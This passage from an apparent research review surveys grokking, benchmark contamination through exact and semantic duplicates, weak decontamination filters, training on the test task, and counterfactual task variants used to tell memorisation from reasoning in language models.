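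*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay in generalising to two mechanisms that develop inside the network. One memorises the training items and forms quickly, while the other implements the general rule and forms slowly. Training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours whichever mechanism gives confident answers with smaller parameters. The penalty for memorising grows with every extra item, while the penalty for the rule stays the same. As a rough illustration, if memorising incurred a penalty of 1 unit per item and the rule incurred 1,000 units in total, weight decay would favour the rule for any training set of more than 1,000 items. Below this critical size, the network would never switch to the rule, however long it trained.

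The researchers confirmed two predictions of the theory. A network that had already learned the rule went back to memorising when they continued training it on a set well below the critical size. A network trained on a set close to the critical size improved late, and only to 83% accuracy on new items. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

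Generalisation is not always delayed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports more than 17,000 runs on modular division with networks of many sizes, and about a fifth of the runs showed no delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had to limit training to 20% of an addition table to produce a delay reliably.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, find that larger models need more data before they generalise. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, probably because the extra capacity was used differently in the two studies. A large model trained on one small dataset has plenty of room to memorise it. In a mixture of tasks, the common ones take up much of the capacity, so a larger model has more left for the rare ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that the switch from memorising to generalising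 was smoother on language data than on artificial tasks.

Grokking is harder to detect in ordinary pretraining, where a model trains on most texts only once and nobody sets aside half of each task's examples for testing. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low, then matched groups of such texts with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later.

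Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this study finetuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For each pair, they checked whether the phrase containing the contrast had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified for the analysis, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on phrases that had appeared in the training text than on phrases that had not, and the gap narrowed as training continued. Random splits of the same sizes did not produce such a lag. However, phrases that occur word for word in web text tend to consist of common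 words, so some of the early advantage may come from word frequency rather than exposure to the phrase.

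## Benchmark questions in the training data: exact copies and semantic duplicates

A benchmark score should measure how well a model solves problems it has not trained on. But many benchmarks are public, and their questions and answers often end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Exact copies of a question can raise a model's score through verbatim memorisation alone. Reworded copies and new problems of the same kind can raise it too, but then it is harder to tell whether the model has gained a useful skill or only got better at one test.

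### Exact copies in pretraining

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The test set contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all.

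Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to accuracy. At around 100 copies accuracy rose sharply, and with the most copies it was close to 100%. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. Reaching the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 200,000 copies. If accuracy depends on the share rather than the number of copies, as the Hubble experiments suggest, stray copies on the web are unlikely to have such a large effect.

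The researchers then tested the models on the same problems with only the wording or only the numbers changed. The largest model scored at most 0.04% on the reworded problems and 0% on the renumbered ones, however many copies it had trained on, even when it could recite thousands of the original solutions. However, these models are too small to solve competition problems, and the one trained without any copies did just as badly. The result shows that recitation depended on the exact wording, but the test could hardly have detected a slight gain in mathematical skill.

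Contamination affects the loss much sooner than it affects accuracy. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the MATH solutions:

L = E + C₀/C^α

C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. With just one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, so by this estimate one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computation on clean data would. But the limit was extrapolated from five small models, and ordinary web pages look little like MATH solutions, so a single copy probably also teaches the model their notation and layout.

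Further training can undo the effect. After training on up to 16 times as much fresh web text, models with few copies got better at predicting the MATH solutions, while models with many copies got worse because the copies became a smaller share of their data. Finetuning on MATH's separate training problems likewise lowered the test loss of models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had trained on more. The researchers suspect that finetuning teaches the more contaminated models some mathematics but makes them forget the copied solutions, which had reduced their test loss by far more. A lower test score after finetuning may therefore mean that the model is forgetting copied solutions.

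The gain also depends on the temperature at which the model generates its answers. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks its most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on 1,000. Accuracy fell most on problems with long solutions. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those with solutions of 400 tokens.

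Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model completes 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. However, a recited passage gets easier as it goes on, because the text so far identifies it more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the tth token as roughly E + A/t^α, with constants fitted separately for each model. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the model has a fixed chance of completing a solution of any length. If α is below 1, the total keeps growing and long solutions eventually fail. A temperature of τ changes α to about α/τ. A model with α = 0.8 can therefore recite long solutions at a temperature of 0.5, where the effective value is 1.6, but not at a temperature of 1.

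The paper suggests using high temperatures to tell memorised answers from real ability. This may work, but high temperatures also worsen answers that come from real ability, and these models had too little real ability for a proper comparison.

### Freshly written problems

The number of copies in the training data is usually unknown for models that people use, so researchers have compared scores on public problems with scores on new ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a private set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. The new set matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

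The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Even the most affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

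Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or perhaps the models could solve the problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that answers nearly every question correctly also has little room for a gap, however many copies of the questions it has trained on.

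GSM8K is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models had passed 95% by mid-2024. Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can detect memorised items but not shallow generalisation, a limit that later work makes clearer. GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that a model trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both.

### Semantic duplicates in a public corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test items. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. So did 75.9% of problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming. The single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

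A further classification by a language model, covering 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs, shows what these duplicates look like.

| Kind of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
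| Complementary problem, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest category is also the most debatable. One accepted pair matches a test problem about binary strings with a training problem about lists of numbers. The test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of the string. The training problem asks for the largest sum of any stretch of the list. The two are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this takes some skill. If such pairs are treated as examples of a method instead of duplicates, far fewer than 76% of the CodeForces problems have a true duplicate.

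The 100% figure for MBPP could arise without anyone leaking the benchmark, because people keep writing the same elementary functions. One MBPP problem asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the search found such a function in another programming language. Almost any large collection of code would probably contain one.

### Why standard filters miss them

Developers usually decontaminate their data by deleting texts that share a run of words or characters with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine published descriptions of the practice, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who matched runs of words or tokens and gave the length used runs of between 10 and 20. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check for texts with similar meaning, and it gave no details.

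They then applied several of these filters to the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's match of 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

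The comparison may slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data and may have removed some of the copies that word matching catches. Still, word matching cannot remove a problem that shares no wording with the test item.

Some developers now also check for test questions that are reworded in the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, near-duplicate search and a semantic assessment. That makes about 5 million possible pairs, which is manageable. Pretraining data contain vastly more texts, so developers would need a judge that uses much less compute. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned two smaller models for this purpose, which recognised 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates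 in validation data, with few false alarms.

A filter that removed every semantic duplicate of MBPP would also delete much of the elementary code from which a model learns to program. Such a filter makes sense for logic puzzles that exist only in a benchmark, but much less sense for tasks that are common in ordinary work.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, MuSR, whose murder mysteries require the solver to identify which of two suspects is guilty, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning for each training item.

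They also made their own semantic duplicates. For MuSR, a program generates each mystery from a tree of facts, so they could produce a new story from the same tree or change facts that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the questions and wrote alternative Python solutions. They used related benchmarks as controls: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

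| Benchmark and training data | Half trained on | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no finetuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| **ZebraLogic**, no finetuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
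| Shuffled, swapped and paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| **MBPP**, no finetuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, even training on exact copies of half the test questions helped equally with both halves, so hardly any of the gain came from memorising particular stories. For the half the model did not train on, the "duplicates" are other murder mysteries from the same generator. New mysteries with no counterpart in the test set would probably have helped as much. The 21-point gain therefore looks like an effect of task frequency, since the model had trained on almost no puzzles of this kind before and had trained on many afterwards.

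MBPP shows a clearer effect of memorisation. Training on exact copies of half the questions raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the other. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively, so varied versions helped less with the particular questions and more with the others. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a model trained on reworded biographies could use facts that a model trained on repeated ones could only recite.

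The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret, because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles in the half that was meant to be unseen. The researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the model's reinforcement learning data, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. The benchmark was still difficult for Olmo 3, whose published score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning.

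The similar texts that were not duplicates helped little on MuSR and MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. The paper concludes that duplication matters more than topic. The comparison is weak for MuSR, because the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a puzzle like those in the benchmark. They differ from the test items in topic and format as well as logic.

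Part of the gain also comes from the teacher model. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR by itself. The finetuned model reached 86–87% when Opus wrote the reasoning and about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. Web pages that happen to duplicate a test item seldom include such careful explanations.

### A more realistic dose

The training data in the experiments above was almost all duplicates. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the closest 0.1% of training texts to an MBPP item, about 40% were semantic duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. They therefore made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items and used these to replace 500 ordinary examples in a finetuning set of 10,000. For comparison, they used a clean set with no duplicates and a set with four exact copies of each item instead. The table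 shows accuracy after ten passes over the data.

| Model and test items | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, trained on | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

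Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and the results with exact copies did not differ significantly from this in any model. The Qwen models trained on exact copies correctly answered almost every item they had trained on, as expected after 40 exposures to each (four copies in each of ten passes).

The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. With two suspects, random guessing gives 50%, so the model trained on clean data was at chance. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models did equally well on unseen items, and part of the later gap came from the clean model falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. For the Qwen models, the contaminated models' advantage was already significant after five passes.

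The duplication rate comes from elementary Python exercises and may be realistic for them, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR items. One model was also trained on 500 murder mysteries and the other on none, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of duplicating test items from the effect of training on murder mysteries in general. A run with 500 newly generated mysteries, unrelated to any test item, would separate the two.

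### How shallow the gains are

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow because they mostly did not carry over to the control benchmarks. The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and practice with logic grids is unlikely to help with those. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend using a control on which the model already does well.

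HumanEval is the only control that closely matches its benchmark, MBPP, and on which the model started well above chance. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective in the realistic test. The experiments therefore establish that practice on some of a benchmark's questions improves performance on its other questions, but they leave open how often the improvement is limited to that benchmark.

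Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, since the results suggest that part of the gain on benchmarks is shallow, not that the gains are illusory. They also consider the objection that developers may no longer care much about generalisation to unfamiliar problems if they can put examples of every common task into the training data. They accept that this could work in practice, but reply that developers should then say openly that the test items are not independent of the training data. They add that even very good interpolation between familiar examples may not be equivalent to solving unfamiliar problems.

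### Why the two experiments disagree

In the MATH experiment, hundreds of copies of a problem did not help the model solve even a reworded version of it, but in the MuSR experiments, duplicates helped with entirely different stories. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The models in the MATH experiment were trained from scratch and were at least 20 times smaller than the ones Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned. The finetuned models could already follow a story and draw inferences from it, so they only had to learn from a few hundred examples how to apply those skills to a murder mystery. A small model trained from scratch can lower its loss much more easily by memorising a solution than by learning competition mathematics.

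The training examples also differed. MATH covers many kinds of problem, and its human-written solutions are often terse. The MuSR mysteries all share one structure and came with detailed reasoning from a strong model, so working through 125 of them gives a good idea of how to solve the next. Finally, the MATH models scored almost zero on altered problems, which could hide a small improvement, whereas MuSR scores had plenty of room to rise.

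Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that finetuning their small models on MATH's training problems lowered the loss on test problems when there had been little contamination, which is a sign of generalisation. Finetuning a 7-billion-parameter model on copies of MATH problems, once with the original solutions and once with detailed reasoning, would show how much the reasoning contributes.

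### Training on the test task

Scores can also rise when the training data contains no exact or semantic copies of test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation task into training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

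They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted accuracy A to

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation.

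The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then finetuned every model on the same practice data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. This reduced the lead to about half a point on both tests, which was no longer statistically significant. The newer models improved little while the older ones improved a great deal, presumably because the newer models had already trained on similar data.

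Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers finetuned only some of the older models, which gave them a lead over the rest of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the lead of the newer models. Finetuning all the older models then removed this lead. In the second, the researchers tested two other benchmarks in two formats. Newer and older models did equally well when each possible answer was scored by its probability as a continuation of the question, but the newer models did better when the options were listed and the model had to choose one. Since the questions were the same in both formats, practice with multiple-choice tests would explain this difference better than memorised questions, which would not explain it.

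Finetuning on the task also makes abilities look less sudden. Models often score at chance on MMLU until computation passes some threshold, and then accuracy climbs. After finetuning, much smaller models scored above chance, and accuracy rose more steadily with computation.

These results show that a higher score for the same amount of computation can come from a different choice of training data, without the model learning more efficiently. They do not show that the newer models' skills were false, since working through 600,000 mathematics problems is a reasonable way to learn arithmetic. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the tests on Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 suggest that practice still matters in later models, because 500 mysteries in a set of 10,000 examples were enough to produce a clear gain.

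### Word overlap between corpus and benchmark

A much cruder kind of similarity also predicts scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare how often words appear in a corpus and in a benchmark, ignoring their order. Their measure is the cross-entropy

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. Lower values mean a closer match. If "boil" makes up 1% of a benchmark's words, it adds 0.13 bits to the total when it is one word in 10,000 in the corpus, and 0.20 bits when it is one in a million.

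The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different web corpora, using the same training method and the same number of tokens at each model size. When they compared three corpora on eight benchmarks, a closer word match went with higher accuracy every time. Chance would put three corpora in the right order one time in six, so eight matches out of eight are very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the overlap between benchmarks. But the corpora also differ in quality and genre, which could affect both the word match and the scores.

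To deal with this, Kim and colleagues selected documents from one corpus at a time. They ranked documents by how much each one improved the word match with seven target benchmarks, then trained models on equal amounts of text drawn from the top 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the ranking, or from the whole corpus. In one corpus, accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit fall in cross-entropy, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. In a second corpus, accuracy on the targets rose by about 8 points per bit.

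Exact copies of test items explain little of the gain. Removing the test items that shared a 13-word run with the corpus changed it by at most 0.05 points. When the researchers instead deleted the matching documents and retrained a model, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained. But this kind of check missed nearly all the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3. Documents that use a benchmark's vocabulary are also likely to discuss the same subjects, and some may pose the same problems. The shared words themselves may therefore matter less than these similarities in content.

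The measure did not rank the corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. The experiments mostly cover models without post-training that choose between given answers by probability. Common wording could easily help in this type of test. The researchers knew the target benchmarks when they selected the documents, so they treat the gain as an upper limit on what a better word match can achieve.

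### Contamination in reasoning models

Without access to the training data, testers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Most methods rely on a model being more confident about text it has trained on than about similar text it has not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such methods on models they had deliberately contaminated and found that the methods work poorly on models trained to reason.

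One reason is that the model trains on long written reasoning, which developers do not usually publish, while the tester has only the question and the final answer. Reinforcement learning also narrows the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar questions, which makes earlier contamination harder to detect even though the inflated scores largely remain. When Wang and colleagues finetuned models that could already reason on benchmark questions with worked solutions, the effect spread beyond the copied items, much as it did in the MuSR experiments. The models also became more confident about similar questions outside the training set, so a method that compares confidence on trained and untrained questions finds little difference.

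## Familiar tasks with changed rules, numbers or wording

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can change a familiar task and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model uses a general method, and fall if it relies on a stored answer or a procedure that fits only the usual case. This test works only if the altered task is as hard and as clear as the original, which is not true of many altered tasks.

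The meaning of a fall in accuracy also depends on what the tester changes. Changing the numbers or names leaves the solution method intact, so it mainly exposes memorised answers. A small edit that makes the usual method fail can show that the model applies that method even where it doesn't work. Changing a rule, such as asking for addition in base 9, tests whether the model can carry out a familiar procedure under unfamiliar conditions.

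### The same reasoning under unusual conditions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions people usually take for granted. An ordinary benchmark tests new inputs under the usual conditions, but Wu and colleagues changed the conditions. When the task is addition, for example, x is a pair of numbers and w is the number base. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where each column carries at nine.

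"Reasoning or Reciting?" (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 on 11 familiar tasks with changed rules. One task uses "ThonPy", an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, the model must judge whether a chess opening is legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares.

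A model might fail such a task only because it misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers paired each task with a much simpler check. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one (20 comes after 18). For ThonPy, they asked for the value of short expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to reason step by step.

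| Task | Usual condition | Changed condition | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Items numbered from 0 | Items numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging chess openings | Standard board | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a map | Usual directions | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
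| Logical deduction | Mostly true premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed condition but could not apply it reliably. Its chess score was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues accept that some changed tasks may be harder. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10. But this does not explain why GPT-4, when not told to reason step by step, scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Base 8 is further from base 10, but it is much more common because programmers use it. This resembles the contrast between common and rare cipher shifts, and again suggests that frequency affects performance.

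However, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it had not simply memorised sums. Models that did better under the usual conditions also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. They suggest, without having tested people, that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had to hurry, but would manage with enough time. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

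### New numbers in the same problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates to generate new versions with different names and numbers. It argued that models' apparent reasoning may consist largely of matching patterns from their training data. An earlier project had done the same for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. On the new versions, models up to GPT-4 lost 58–80% of their original accuracy.

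Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *MATH-Perturb* that newer models handle new numbers much better. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had 12 doctoral students write two altered versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version, which usually has new numbers, but an equally small edit makes that method fail on the hard version. Both versions have a different answer from the original. The researchers did not let models run code, because a brute-force program can solve many of the problems.

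| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

New numbers made almost no difference to the two reasoning models at the top of the table, but a large difference to MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's public training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set. Its accuracy on the training problems fell to 7.3% when the annotators changed them slightly, so nearly all of its advantage on these problems depended on their exact form. Similarly, the small models that had trained on copies of MATH could not solve reworded versions.

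As with GSM1k, a good score on this kind of test does not rule out shallow generalisation.

### A small edit that changes the method

All 18 models in MATH-Perturb did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 15.8 percentage points for o1-mini and 27.6 for GPT-4o. But the hard versions are also more difficult to solve, because annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number so large that the solver needed a general formula. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and added difficulty.

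The wrong answers are more informative, especially those that would have been right for the original problem. One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The person in the middle seat must now present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

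Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the modified problem in half of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten wrong attempts, it reduced the problem to the original and followed the original solution, which was not in the prompt. Huang, Guo and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this kind of memorisation. They argue that such errors will matter more as models make fewer ordinary mistakes.

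With only 20 errors per model, these percentages are rough. A matching wrong answer also doesn't prove recall, because someone who had never seen the original problem could overlook the order of presenters and get 1/12. Editing newly written problems in the same way would help test this. If models gave the answer to the unedited version just as often, carelessness would explain the errors better than memory.

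### Puzzles that look like famous ones

Recall is easier to recognise with famous puzzles because their answers are well known. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants, many of which have trivial answers. The strongest models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

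In one original puzzle, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle and each sets off along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the intended answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

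However, the altered phrase reads like a typing error. One model wrote that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction", which is a sensible response to someone who seems to have misquoted a famous puzzle. Its answer shows that it had learned the original, but not that it could not solve the variant.

This excuse is less convincing for a riddle about a condemned man who must choose between a raging fire, trained shooters and hungry lions. In the traditional version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they are dead and their room is safe. In the variant, they have not eaten for three days. One model still gave the traditional answer, falsely claiming that lions could not survive that long without food or water.

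Some variants also have more than one reasonable answer. In one, the question is how a dog crossed a river without getting its fur wet, and the only accepted answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice of answers, for example by asking whether a bald dog or a frozen river was more likely.

They also tried a prompt that told models not to use memorised solutions or assume a standard interpretation. This raised the accuracy of five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. One would expect a bigger gain if the models had failed mostly because they were correcting apparent errors in the questions. But the prompt also told them to work step by step and check their answers, so the gain cannot be attributed to literal reading alone. The paper states that people do much better on the variants, but it reports no human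 scores.

### Arithmetic with new rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates its questions at test time, so no model can have trained on those exact questions. It takes short calculations from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and applies one of nine changes. In one, a plus sign means multiplication. In others, the solver has to add a constant to every result, reverse the digits of every number, or give the answer in another base.

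The researchers either state the rule or leave the model to infer it from solved examples. The table shows average accuracy over the nine changes.

| Model and prompt | No examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rule stated | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5, rule not stated | 19.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, rule stated | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, rule not stated | 19.8% | 47.2% |

A model given neither the new rule nor an example has no indication that anything has changed. It still answers about 20% of the questions correctly, because the ordinary answers to those questions are also correct under the new rule.

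GPT-5's result with both a rule and examples suggests that changed arithmetic is no longer a serious obstacle for strong reasoning models. Some of its errors without examples may also be due to unclear rules. When the rule is to exchange two digits, MATHEMAGIC's definition applies the exchange to both the question and the answer. Yet one of its sample prompts, with 1 and 7 exchanged, gives 10 × 3 as 210. Under the definition, 10 × 3 becomes 70 × 3 = 210, and exchanging the digits in that result gives 270. A model given only the short description could easily make the same mistake.

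Weaker models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues classified the errors of Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, and found that it frequently gave the standard answer when given few examples. With more examples, it made fewer of these errors and more failed attempts at the new rule. For exchanged and reversed digits, it still often gave the standard answer after 512 examples.

Extra training on ordinary mathematics may make it harder for a model to learn a new rule. Given 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the examples. Training on changed rules did not teach a general skill. When the researchers finetuned the general model on eight of the nine changes and tested it on the remaining one, it improved markedly only at negating the result,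 the simplest change. Its accuracy on exchanged digits fell by 25.5 percentage points.

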